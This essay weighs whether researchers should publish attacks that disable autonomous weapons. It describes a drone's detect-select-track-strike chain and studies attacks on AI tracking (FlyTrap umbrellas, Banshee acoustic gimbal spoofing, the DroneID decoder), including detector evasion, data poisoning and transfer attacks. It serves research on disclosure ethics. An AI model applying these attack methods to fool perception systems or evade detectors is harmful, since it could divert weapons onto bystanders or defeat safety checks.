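# Whether to publish attacks that could disable autonomous weapons

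## What is an autonomous weapon, and how can it be attacked?

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human decisions once a person has switched it on. It compares its sensor readings with a target description that people set in advance. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), its operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. A remotely piloted drone that drops grenades is not an autonomous weapon, because its pilot picks each target. Autonomous weapons predate modern AI. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack) that can strike radar transmitters whose positions nobody knew at launch.

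Newer autonomous weapons find their targets with cameras and AI models, which exposes them to newer kinds of interference. Security researchers have found ways to make camera-guided drones and robots lose a target, crash or obey the wrong instruction, and the same weaknesses can exist in weapons. Anyone who finds such a weakness has to decide whether to publish it, in how much detail, and whom to tell first. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) describes robotics as a field with no specific regulation on the harmful use of open research and little guidance for researchers.

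### From camera to strike

Makers of such weapons rarely explain them in public. An exception is Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), in which a Swedish AI company describes a system that it flew on a small drone in northern winter conditions, at −18 °C, with no operator involved while the drone pursued its target. The targets were missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. With the final strike added, the chain runs like this:

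1. **Sense.** A camera delivers about 30 images a second.
2. **Detect.** A neural network marks the objects it recognises in each image and gives each a class ("radar vehicle") and a confidence score. The software then works out how far away the object is from its apparent size, since it holds the real dimensions of each class.
3. **Select.** A scoring formula ranks everything the drone has detected, by criteria that people set for the mission. The object with the highest score becomes the target.
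4. **Track.** The software follows the target from image to image. If the target disappears behind cover, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps looking.
5. **Steer.** A control loop corrects the flight path 30 to 50 times a second so that the drone keeps closing in.
6. **Strike.** The drone detonates or releases its explosive.

The drone moves at roughly 20 metres a second and takes about 30 milliseconds to process an image, so it flies about 60 centimetres before it can react to what the image shows. Distance estimates from single images were off by 0.5 to 5 per cent. Averaging the estimates from many images, with more weight on the confident ones, brought them within one or two metres of the true position.

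That averaging absorbs brief errors but does much less against persistent ones, because each step builds on the output of the one before. If the network keeps classifying a small truck as a large launcher, the software overestimates the object's size, so it places the object too far away and gets the ranking wrong too. An attacker who can cause one persistent error near the start of the chain may not need to attack the later steps.

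### Where an attack can enter

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make an AI system err. The easiest way to deliver one is to change the scene in front of the camera. A printed pattern, a coat of paint or a decoy changes what the network detects, and the attacker needs no access to the weapon. Weather and ordinary camouflage can have a similar but cruder effect. Scaleout reports that heavy fog and low-contrast snow challenged its models, and warns that camouflage and unfamiliar targets degrade their performance over time. A deliberate pattern can go further than fog by making the network report something that is not there.

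Attackers can also target the sensor itself, by shining light into a camera or sending false signals to a satellite-navigation receiver. These attacks corrupt the sensor's measurements without changing the scene.

A third way to attack an autonomous weapon is through its software. Righetti and Boulanin warn that hackers could exploit flaws in open-source robotics software to gain control of robots. They cite a survey in which most users of ROS, a widely used open software system for robots, admitted to investing too little in security. Attackers can also corrupt the data from which a model learns. In Scaleout's design, ground stations retrain the detection model on what their own unit has recorded, and the system merges these updates into one model for all of them. A corrupted update could presumably reach every station this way. The company offers a toolkit that simulates poisoned data and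 hidden backdoors, according to its home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*.

Finally, an enemy can jam or imitate the radio link. This has been the usual way to stop a drone, and it is a large part of why militaries want autonomy. A drone that selects targets without a link to its operator is essentially immune to jamming of that link, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. So as weapons become more autonomous, people who want to stop them increasingly have to attack through the scene, the sensor or the software. This makes research on adversarial attacks more valuable, both to defenders and to everyone else, than it was when every drone had a pilot.

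How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the system's inner workings, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only observe the system from outside. A transfer attack, which is built against one model but also works against another, falls between the two. An attacker who cannot examine a weapon's inner workings may practise on a similar model that anyone can download.

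Attackers sometimes learn how a system works by stealing its software. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the AI company Anthropic, describes hackers who stole the complete software development kit of a drone vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. Anthropic connects them with Russian state espionage, and they seemed particularly interested in military drones' control and vision software. Keeping a design secret helps, but a determined state can still steal it.

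### Disable, divert, take over

An attack on an autonomous weapon can end in three ways, and the difference matters a great deal for whether anyone should publish it.

Disabling a weapon makes it stop working, so that it crashes, turns back or permanently loses its target. This protects the people it was about to strike, but it carries some risk, since an armed drone that crashes into a street can still explode. Diverting a weapon makes it strike a different target, which spares the people at the original target but harms whoever is at the new one. Taking over a weapon makes it obey the attacker, who gains a weapon that someone else paid for and that people nearby may still think belongs to its original owner.

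An attack that changes the scene, such as a pattern placed on a roof, will usually disable or divert the weapon. Taking over the weapon generally requires access to its software or radio link, because the attacker needs continuing control, which a pattern cannot give.

An attack meant to disable a drone may instead divert it to another target. Suppose a pattern makes Scaleout's drone lose sight of a vehicle. The drone flies to the last known position and searches while it continues to rank the objects in view, so another object may rise to the top of the list. Someone who meant only to hide a truck may have sent the drone to the next truck along. A researcher who tests the attack on a consumer drone with one person in an empty field would not discover this, because there is no second target.

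### How far such weapons exist

Partial autonomy is already common. DroneXL (2026), a trade outlet, reports that the company NORDA has supplied Ukrainian front-line units with more than 50,000 modules that take over from the pilot near the end of an attack, at first for the last 400 metres and by summer 2025 for the last 2,000. If a pilot has picked the target, a drone with this module is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The module still does the tracking and steering, though, so an attack on tracking would affect it too.

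In January 2026, a drone completed the full chain from search to strike in a test over a snow-covered Swedish range. It found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone came from the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition programme of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors and ran Scaleout's software. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. People had set the mission's limits and pressed the start button, and a pilot with a continuous connection stood by but did not step in. BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the strike in its own release on the event. One staged flight is not enough to estimate an error rate, and as of the Tom's Hardware report, NATO had not ordered the weapon and it had not been used in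 combat.

Russia has probably gone further. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Part of the evidence comes from intercepted drones, in which Ukrainian analysts found enough computing power to run AI perception on board but no parts that would let an operator control them. V2U drones also appear to coordinate in groups using visual markings. If so, the markings are another thing an adversary could imitate.

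Small teams are also trying to build autonomous weapons. Anthropic's report, from September 2026, describes a group in Russia that used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. The onboard model could select targets, including a class called "person", and order detonation with no human involved. The group trained its image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", and used a fixed point in Donetsk Oblast as its demonstration target. Anthropic believes the developers were freelancers with ties to a regional university, not a state body, and could not verify their claims of government funding. They had loaded code onto real circuit boards and were testing the rest in simulation when Anthropic banned their accounts. The report gives no sign that the swarm ever flew. But the group began work only in mid-May 2026, which gives some idea of how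 much a few people with an AI coding tool can now attempt.

### What the law says so far

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Negotiators have spent more than a decade on more specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

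In early September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts agreed on a non-binding text that sets out elements of a possible instrument. The United States and Russia pushed through late changes, including to the part on human judgment and control. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that they had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours.

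The convention's review conference took up the text in Geneva that November and ended in the early hours of the 21st. States gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier.

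A researcher who publishes a way to disable an autonomous weapon cannot justify it by citing a treaty that bans the whole class, as one might with blinding lasers. Some uses of these weapons will be lawful and others will not, and the attack works equally well against both.

### Why research on consumer drones matters here

Most published attacks target consumer machines, but autonomous weapons use largely the same parts. Scaleout's winter flight used YOLOv8 Nano, a small, openly available model for finding objects in images, running on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a computer board that hobbyists can buy. Righetti and Boulanin report that drone makers in Ukraine build attack drones on Betaflight, a free flight-control program. ROS has a military offshoot. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems and found mainly commercial-grade electronics, more than half of them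 from companies headquartered in the United States. The think tank's companion study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes Ukrainian developers who run small models on cheap chips and train them partly on open data from social media.

A consumer drone that follows and films a cyclist goes through the same steps as the weapon, up to the strike. An attack that makes the drone lose the cyclist might therefore also make a weapon lose a vehicle. Someone would have to test this, because weapon makers retrain their models on their own footage and the attack may not transfer.

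This makes the work dual-use research, meaning its results can be used to protect or to harm. The US Office of Technology Assessment coined "dual-use" in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful uses. Righetti and Boulanin use it more broadly for a well-meant result with a possible harmful use. Attacks on weapons fit the term oddly, because the attack may be the protective use and the repair may be the harmful one.

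In computer security, the standard way to handle a flaw is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public later, usually after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. This practice assumes that fixing a flaw benefits everyone, but fixing a flaw in a weapon may leave the people the weapon could harm worse off.

The decision to publish can be judged by its outcomes or by people's rights. In outcome-based ethics, an act is judged by its consequences for everyone it affects, so the question is whether publication would save more people than it endangers. The answer depends heavily on added help, which is whatever a publication gives a user beyond what that user would have found or had anyway. In rights-based ethics, people have claims that others must respect even when violating them would produce a better total outcome, such as a claim not to be killed without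 justification. A researcher might therefore owe something to the people a weapon threatens, and might also do wrong by giving an attacker the means to turn it on somebody else, whether or not publication would save more people overall.

Suppose a doctoral student finds that a printed sheet on the roof of a van makes a popular open tracking model lose the van. She has tested it only on a consumer drone, but attack drones may well use the same model. If she publishes, a hospital near the front can put the sheet on its ambulances, and a militia can put it on the trucks that carry its rockets. The attack drone's maker can also read the paper and retrain the model so that the sheet no longer works. If she tells only the maker, it may retrain the model before any ambulance driver has heard of the sheet. She then notices that a slightly different print makes the drone follow the car behind the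 van instead.

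## What have researchers done with attacks of this kind?

Both of the student's prints have counterparts in published research. In 2026 two university teams presented attacks on drones that follow a person or vehicle by camera. FlyTrap uses a patterned umbrella to draw the drone in, and Banshee uses sound to make it follow someone else. Both teams tested their attacks on commercial drones and told the manufacturers before publishing, but they made very different decisions about what to release. An older case, which involves no autonomy, is a decoder for a signal that DJI drones broadcast. The signal reveals the pilot's location. Researchers published the decoder during the war in Ukraine, where pilots were already trying to hide the signal from Russian artillery.

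### An umbrella that draws the drone closer

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Irvine, attacked the function that lets a consumer drone follow and film a person at a steady distance. They presented the paper at NDSS, a leading security conference, in February 2026. Most such drones do not measure the distance directly. The tracking software draws a box around the person in each image, and the control software flies the drone forward when the box gets smaller and backward when it gets bigger. In the attack, the person being followed opens a patterned umbrella and points it at the drone. The pattern makes the tracking software draw a smaller box on part of the umbrella, so the drone flies closer, as if the person were walking away.

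Earlier attacks on trackers mostly tried to make the software lose its target. One group of researchers considered that a temporary success, because an operator can select the target again. If the drone comes close enough, people can catch it and look for evidence of who was flying it.

The geometry is simple. An object of height *s* at distance *d* appears in the image with height *f* × *s* / *d*, where *f* is the focal length of the camera, so an object twice as far away looks half as tall. Suppose the drone has settled 12 metres from a person. It then tries to keep the box at height *f* × *s* / 12. If the umbrella makes the box only 75 per cent as tall as it should be, the drone stops advancing when

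0.75 × *f* × *s* / *d* = *f* × *s* / 12, which gives *d* = 0.75 × 12 = 9 metres.

The focal length and the person's height cancel out. The researchers' formula has an extra constant because they compare the box with the umbrella instead of the person. They consider a net gun usable at nine metres. At six metres someone could use a projector to confuse the drone's obstacle sensing, and at half a metre the person can hit the drone with the umbrella. Getting from 12 metres to half a metre requires a box 1/24 of its proper height. For a person 1.7 metres tall, the box would cover about seven centimetres of umbrella. The researchers therefore designed a "progressive" pattern, on which the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches and its camera picks up finer detail.

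They first tested the umbrellas in a white-box setting, on a drone they had built themselves, with four openly available tracking models. Every umbrella brought the drone within net-gun range in every trial, and the two progressive ones also brought it within half a metre every time. For safety, though, the drone did not fly. An experimenter carried it forward until the box was back to its original size. The trials began at seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, so if these were a metre apart, four of the seven were already within net-gun range. The half-metre result is better evidence because every trial began at least 6 metres away.

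The black-box tests used ten real flights with each of three commercial drones. The figures below are the share of flights in which the drone ended up within each distance.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m (net gun) | Within 6 m (projector) | Within 0.5 m (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 60% |
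| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 80% |

The two lighter drones rushed at the umbrella. The researchers suspect that these models lack a check on the tracker's output that the Mini 4 Pro has. With only ten flights, six successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to nearly 90%.

Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and it worked on all three. Its pattern looks rather like a standing person, and it was not one of the progressive designs. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten tests, which suggests that the patterned umbrella worked because of its pattern and not because it hid the person. In tests of how well patterns made for one open model transferred to another, the person-like patterns averaged 13.1 per cent on the paper's measure of success and the progressive ones 4.0 per cent.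 So the most powerful version of FlyTrap helps mainly somebody who already knows which tracker the drone uses.

The FlyTrap researchers first told the drones' makers, which Tom's Hardware's *California scientists' FlyTrap attack on DJI drones demonstrated* identifies as DJI and HoverAir. They then released the code, the video data, the tracking models and the finished patterns, with instructions for rerunning the computer experiments on a single machine. They left out only the physical experiments, on the grounds that other people would lack the hardware. They also reported how to get past existing defences. With an adjusted pattern, one published detector raised the alarm in 2.8 per cent of cases, down from 60.7 per cent.

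Their threat model, the part of a security paper that sets out who the attacker is and what they can do, is unusual. The person with the umbrella is a threat to public security if the drone belongs to the police or a border force, but may be defending their own life or privacy if it belongs to a stalker or is armed. The researchers conclude that the attack "can be exploited for social good". To support the example of an armed drone, they cite news reports on drones in Ukraine, including one on target-seeking drones.

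Their ethics section mentions none of this. One of its three short paragraphs covers disclosure to the makers. The other two concern the institutional review board (IRB), the university body that reviews research on human subjects. They cover the filming of the researchers themselves and an online survey that asked 200 people whether the umbrella looked suspicious. The paper never discusses whether releasing the patterns might help or harm anyone under an armed drone.

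NextGen Defense did connect FlyTrap to weapons, introducing it as a surprisingly simple way to defend against strike drones, although it had not been tested on any. The umbrella draws a drone closer by exploiting its effort to keep its distance. A drone that explodes on impact is already trying to reach its target, so drawing it closer would help it. DroneXL kept to the uses raised in the paper, noting that the umbrella could help a criminal escape a police drone or a stalking victim get rid of the drone following them. UC Irvine's announcement (2026) quotes Xie as saying that police and security agencies should reconsider using drones that are so easy to seize.

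### A sound that turns the camera

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses sound to turn a drone's camera away from what it is filming. The paper, from the University of Michigan and the University of Arizona, appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Camera drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the picture steady. A gyroscope in the mount senses rotation, and the motors turn the camera the other way to cancel it. The gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating mass, and sound at the right pitch makes this mass swing as if the mount were rotating. The motors then correct for a rotation that never happened, which turns the camera off its target.

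Earlier researchers had shown that sound can disturb a gimbal. Li and colleagues worked out how to keep the camera turning in a chosen direction and used this to fool the tracking software. Trackers are designed on the assumption that objects move only slightly from one image to the next, so they look for the target close to its last position. If the camera swings by the right amount, a person standing beside the target appears close to the target's predicted position. The tracker then puts its box on this second person, and the drone follows them. The attacker chooses the swing by running an imitation of the drone's tracker and updating it continually from outside observations of the scene.

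Researchers describe two uses. In a takeover, the drone stops following its owner and follows the attacker, who can lead it away. In an escape, a suspect under surveillance gets the drone to follow someone else.

The researchers simulated the Banshee attack on five tracking programs and two gimbals, whose response to sound they had measured on real hardware. Each case had 108 trials, with pedestrians or cars as targets. On average, the tracker switched to the wrong target in 75.0 per cent of trials and lost the target in another 18.6 per cent. They add these together and report that the attack "disabled" tracking in 93.6 per cent. That label is misleading for weapons, because only the 18.6 per cent would count as disabling one, while the 75.0 per cent would count as diverting it.

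The comparison runs without an attack support the main result, though the paper goes slightly too far in calling switching in these runs negligible. In normal conditions, four of the five trackers never switched, but the fifth did so in 11.1 per cent of trials. In simulated gusts, another switched in 17.6 per cent of trials. Gusts alone also made one tracker lose its target in 75 per cent of trials.

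A tracker designed to ignore distracting objects nearby was the easiest to divert. It switched targets in 92.6 per cent of trials with one gimbal and 97.2 per cent with the other. One of the simplest trackers switched in fewer than 60 per cent of trials with either gimbal, partly because it more often lost the target instead. According to the paper, the more robust trackers hold on to a track even after it has gone wrong. If this carries over to weapons, making a tracker harder to shake off could also make a disturbed weapon more likely to strike somebody else.

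Li and colleagues then tested the attack on real equipment, in ten bench set-ups and one flying set-up. On average, it switched the target in 79.1 per cent of trials, and switched or lost it in 95.5 per cent. In the flying set-up, where an industrial-grade drone hovered at about five metres and used its own closed tracking software, the rates were 60 and 80 per cent respectively. The flight also required the researchers to fix a sound-emitting device to the drone beforehand, which they suggest an attacker might do by posing as a maintenance technician.

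In bench tests, a loudspeaker worked without touching the gimbal, but only from about ten centimetres away. The paper cites other work suggesting that sound or lasers could reach beyond 100 metres, but does not demonstrate this. At present Banshee is of little use against an incoming weapon, because anyone who could attach a device to an enemy's drone would have easier ways to stop it.

### What Banshee's authors held back

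The researchers told the vendor before publishing, and the vendor asked them not to name its products, so they call the two drones HighEndDrone and MidEndDrone. They promise to release full details only once mitigations are available. They have released simulation code, tools for measuring how a gimbal responds to sound, and data they consider harmless, but have withheld software and hardware details that would let someone use the attack directly.

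The paper still gives the sound frequencies that disturb each of the two gimbals, to the nearest hertz, and how strongly each axis of one gimbal responds. It also gives the model numbers of the main electronic components, the loudness and distance of the speaker, and a step-by-step method for planning the camera's movement. It omits the product names and the working program that connects the sensors, the planning and the sound in real time.

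Leaving out the names probably achieves little. The attack, as described, begins with buying a gimbal identical to the target's and measuring it, and the released tools help with the measuring. Anyone who does this needs neither the names nor the printed pitches. The paper attributes the anonymity to the vendor's request in a footnote and to the risk of misuse in its ethics section. According to the footnote, the anonymity does not affect reproducibility. If so, it should not much affect misuse by people with the same skills, although the footnote may be referring only to reproducing the simulation.

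The missing program is a more serious obstacle. Somebody would have to rebuild a system that senses the scene, predicts it and adjusts the sound several times a second, which is hard for most readers but feasible for a competent laboratory. The restriction therefore has some value because it stops most people, but it only delays a capable group, so it protects much less against an army than against a vandal.

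The promise to wait for mitigations also has no deadline. The authors conclude that shielding the gyroscope from sound often requires redesigning the gimbal, so it is practical mainly for future drones. They consider checking the gyroscope against the camera's picture promising, because a software update could add it, but warn that a sophisticated attacker might fool both. For drones already on sale, the full details could therefore stay unpublished indefinitely, a problem that the deadline in coordinated disclosure normally prevents.

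### A receiver that finds the pilot

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, builds a tracking signal called DroneID into its products. The drone broadcasts its own position, its home point and its pilot's position every 0.64 seconds. DJI designed the signal for police and for operators of sites such as airports, and sold them a receiver called AeroScope. The company said the signal was encrypted, but later withdrew the claim.

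In the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's government came to believe that Russian forces were using AeroScopes to find drone pilots and shell them. C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022) reports that a Ukrainian minister publicly asked DJI to block the products that were helping Russia. DJI answered that the signal AeroScopes detect could not be turned off, but drone researchers had quietly shown in 2018 that it could. In May 2022 programmers released a free program that switched the signal off using a command already in DJI's own firmware, and Ukrainian soldiers told one another about it. An officer in one brigade said that drones on which the command no longer worked began to appear around June. A spokesperson for a Ukrainian air-intelligence unit said that Russia could find the unit's pilots and begin to target them within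 five or six minutes.

Meanwhile, other people were learning to read the signal. In July 2022, *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (Bender, 2022) described a working prototype detector built with low-cost radio hardware. By October, C4ISRNET reported that open-source programs let users build their own AeroScopes.

Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues published their attack in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* at NDSS in early 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine. The team, mostly from Ruhr University Bochum, worked out the format of the DroneID signal from DJI's firmware and from radio recordings, confirmed that it was not encrypted, and built a receiver from standard parts. The receiver decoded about 37 per cent of the expected messages, which gave a new position roughly every two seconds, though a single message is enough to locate a pilot.

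They also found 16 security flaws in DJI's products, 14 of which an attacker could trigger remotely through the pilot's smartphone, in some cases crashing the drone in flight. They reported all of these to DJI, which fixed them. The team then released the receiver and the tool they had used to search for flaws. DJI could not patch DroneID in the usual way, because AeroScope depends on reading it. Draft standards in the EU and the US were also about to require drones to broadcast the pilot's position unencrypted.

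One of their findings shows that fixing a flaw can hurt people who depend on it. The team found an undocumented command that replaced the values in the broadcast with the word "fake", which would hide a pilot. DJI considered the command an internal function that outsiders should not have been able to reach, and blocked access to it in its latest model. Whether DJI was responding to the researchers or to the program circulating in Ukraine, pilots near the front lost one way to avoid being shelled.

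The team's receiver probably added very little for the Russian army, which already had AeroScopes. It worked only within about ten metres, and in the notes that accompany the code Schiller and colleagues warn that it is not meant for reliable localisation. They also point to a second decoder that somebody else had developed in parallel. A smaller armed group without an AeroScope might have gained more, since the team had concentrated on understanding the signal and had not tried to extend the range. Pilots gained too, because any who had believed DJI about the encryption now had good reason not to. Ruhr University Bochum's announcement, *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI*, quoted Schiller as saying that "practically anyone" could read the pilot's location with relatively simple methods, a warning to pilots that also informed their enemies.

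The researchers clearly knew about the military use, since their introduction notes that armed forces and civilians had used consumer drones to guide artillery in recent European conflicts and relied on their positions staying private. Their ethics paragraph acknowledges that drones raise moral questions, especially about misuse in conflicts, but says the team has "attempted to avoid discussing these facets". They offer one principle, that a drone should meet the security standards its vendor promises to any user, from a mountain-rescue team to an artillery spotter. This has the advantage of not requiring security researchers to pick sides in a war.

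### Why the choices differ

| | FlyTrap | Banshee | DroneID decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the authors told first | DJI and HoverAir | The vendor, unnamed | DJI |
| Products named | Yes | No, at the vendor's request | Yes |
| Repair | None reported | Redesign, or partial software measures | Software flaws fixed, broadcast still readable |
| Released | Code, data, models, finished patterns | Simulation code, measuring tools, some data | Receiver and flaw-finding tool |
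| Held back for safety | Nothing stated | Working control software and some hardware details | Nothing after the fixes |
| War or weapons | In the threat model, not in the ethics section | In neither | In the ethics paragraph, but set aside |

The researchers give few reasons for their choices, so any explanation involves some guesswork. Whether the makers could repair the problem explains the DroneID release fairly well, since the team waited for the fixes that were possible. It does not explain the difference between FlyTrap and Banshee, because neither team could point to a ready repair. Xie and colleagues published their finished patterns even though they acknowledge that they know of no certified defence for this kind of tracker.

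Part of the difference may come from the form of the attack. FlyTrap is essentially a picture, and the paper includes photographs of the umbrellas. It would be hard to demonstrate the attack publicly without showing what it looks like. Banshee requires hardware and software to work together continuously, so the paper could describe the whole process and leave out one part.

The teams also seem to have had different victims in mind. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, the victim is the drone's owner or the police following a suspect, and the attacker is a thief or a fugitive, so a full release would mostly help the attackers. Xie and colleagues also consider the person under the drone, whom a public pattern could protect. For Schiller and colleagues, the victims included a pilot whom DJI had misinformed, and publishing corrected the misinformation. This fits what each team did, though none of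 them defends its release on these grounds. Xie and colleagues could have argued that people whom drones stalk or hunt should have the umbrella, but their ethics section doesn't.

Reputation and the conventions of the field presumably mattered too. Security researchers gain credit when others can check and reuse their work, and the FlyTrap paper has an appendix that helps others repeat its results. The vendor's request gave the Banshee researchers a reason to be more discreet.

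All three teams treated the manufacturer as the natural party to warn. None reports contacting anyone drones are used against, such as a humanitarian organisation or a group that supports stalking victims. The teams also don't discuss what to do if the manufacturer's customers include an army, or estimate how much help their papers add to what was already available, though the DroneID team does mention the rival decoder and the limits of its own.

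Discussion of who else might get hurt is also missing, and it matters most for Banshee. Li and colleagues mainly treat the "false target" as the attacker or a willing accomplice, but in the escape scenario it may be a passer-by. In the experiments, the second pedestrian stood one to three metres from the first, and the attack succeeded when the drone began to follow the second. An autonomous weapon misled in this way would strike the passer-by, whereas a camera drone would film them.

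## How much does a published attack help against a weapon in the field?

How much a paper helps depends on who reads it. An army with its own laboratories may learn nothing new from an attack that an ambulance service or a militia could not have devised. The attack also has to work on a real weapon outside the laboratory and keep working after the weapon's maker learns about it.

### Who gains from a publication

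In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a way to weigh how much publishing research helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. They wrote it after a dispute about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages from February 2019 because it feared misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that malicious people would build their own version anyway and that defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it. Shevlane and Dafoe examined when those arguments hold.

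They compare how much a publication helps people who would do harm with how much it helps people who would prevent it. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from one another, and on whether they can use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and skill. The help to defenders depends on the same two things, but also a good deal on whether a fix exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

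Publication therefore helps most when readers are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to have found it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a publication. A new idea can help even highly skilled readers, whereas code mainly helps less skilled ones, because more skilled readers could write it themselves from the paper.

Researchers often also argue that another team will soon publish the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision. They suggest asking what one would want the whole field to do, presumably because every team could otherwise excuse itself by pointing to another.

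Shevlane and Dafoe think the balance often favours publishing software flaws. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive it over the internet. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws on their own, so secrecy protects less. Misuse of AI is often harder to fix because it exploits people's habits. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Detection software helps only partly, since attackers can train their systems to evade it and running it on every call may be impractical. Large technology companies defending against misuse would probably have had the relevant insight without the published research. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good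 to security in a significant fraction of cases. They do not weigh its other benefits, such as scientific progress.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument does not fit attacks on autonomous weapons neatly. It mainly concerns people using AI to exploit other people's habits, whereas here somebody is trying to fool the AI in a weapon. The maker can retrain the model and load the new version onto every drone, much as a software company sends out a patch. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, such a good fix should count in favour of publication, but here the fix makes the weapon work again.

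Other flaws are hard to fix, like the one in master-keyed locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. The flaw that Banshee's sound attack exploits is closer to this kind, since shielding the gyroscope often means redesigning the camera mount.

### A worked example

Take the doctoral student's printed sheet, which hides a van from a tracking model. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the sheet works in one encounter in ten with a real weapon. An army would have found the trick without her paper with a chance of 0.9, and a group without laboratories with a chance of 0.2. If both can use the sheet once they know of it, then

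added help = chance that the attack works × (1 − chance of finding it anyway).

| | Army | Group without laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attack works | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of finding it anyway | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Added help | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

In a hundred encounters, the paper saves about one extra vehicle for the army and eight for the group. Those eight could be ambulances or an armed band's trucks full of rockets, so whether the student should publish depends on who is in the group. People often reply that armies already know such things. That is true in this example, but the group gains more from the paper than the army does.

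The group might also struggle to use the published attack. If only half of such groups could print a working sheet, the added help from publication would fall to 0.04.

### From the laboratory to a product

The 0.1 is the easiest of these numbers to check against evidence, though most of that evidence comes from civilian products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at NDSS in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular cars, whose software is secret, against three published attacks that hide a road sign from a camera. They built the attack patterns against open models and ran each of the 30 combinations of attack, open model, car and sign type three times.

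In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car read the sign correctly every time. In the other two, the attack worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, against an average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers reported for transfer to other models. The earlier figures were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8 per cent, failed in all ten of its combinations, while the one with the lowest, 18.9 per cent, produced one of the two successes. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. FlyTrap also transferred unevenly to commercial drones. Only one of its umbrellas worked on them, though it worked on all three drones.

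The cars' memory probably explains part of the failure. Three of the four kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the team had hidden it, and dropped it only after driving past the spot. Seeing the sign for one second was enough for them to store it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach. Scaleout's drone similarly flies to the last place where it saw its target, so a pattern that hides a truck most of the time may not save it.

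The all-or-nothing results also affect who benefits. A chance of 0.1 can mean that a pattern always fools one type of weapon in ten and never fools the other nine. An army that has captured a drone can test many patterns and keep the one that works, but an ambulance service has to put the sheet on the roof without testing it. If testing raises the army's success to 0.5 in the invented example, its added help becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, not far below the group's 0.08.

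None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original authors. Two of the rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals, and the third performed better. The missing code was therefore only an inconvenience for a skilled laboratory, but a militia would presumably get less help from the authors.

### What a drone sees from above

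Road signs are an easy target in one respect, because a car approaches them from a predictable direction. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) studies decals on vehicle roofs as an aircraft would see them. The decals were designed within limits that most earlier work had left out, including the colours a particular printer can produce and the detail a camera loses with height.

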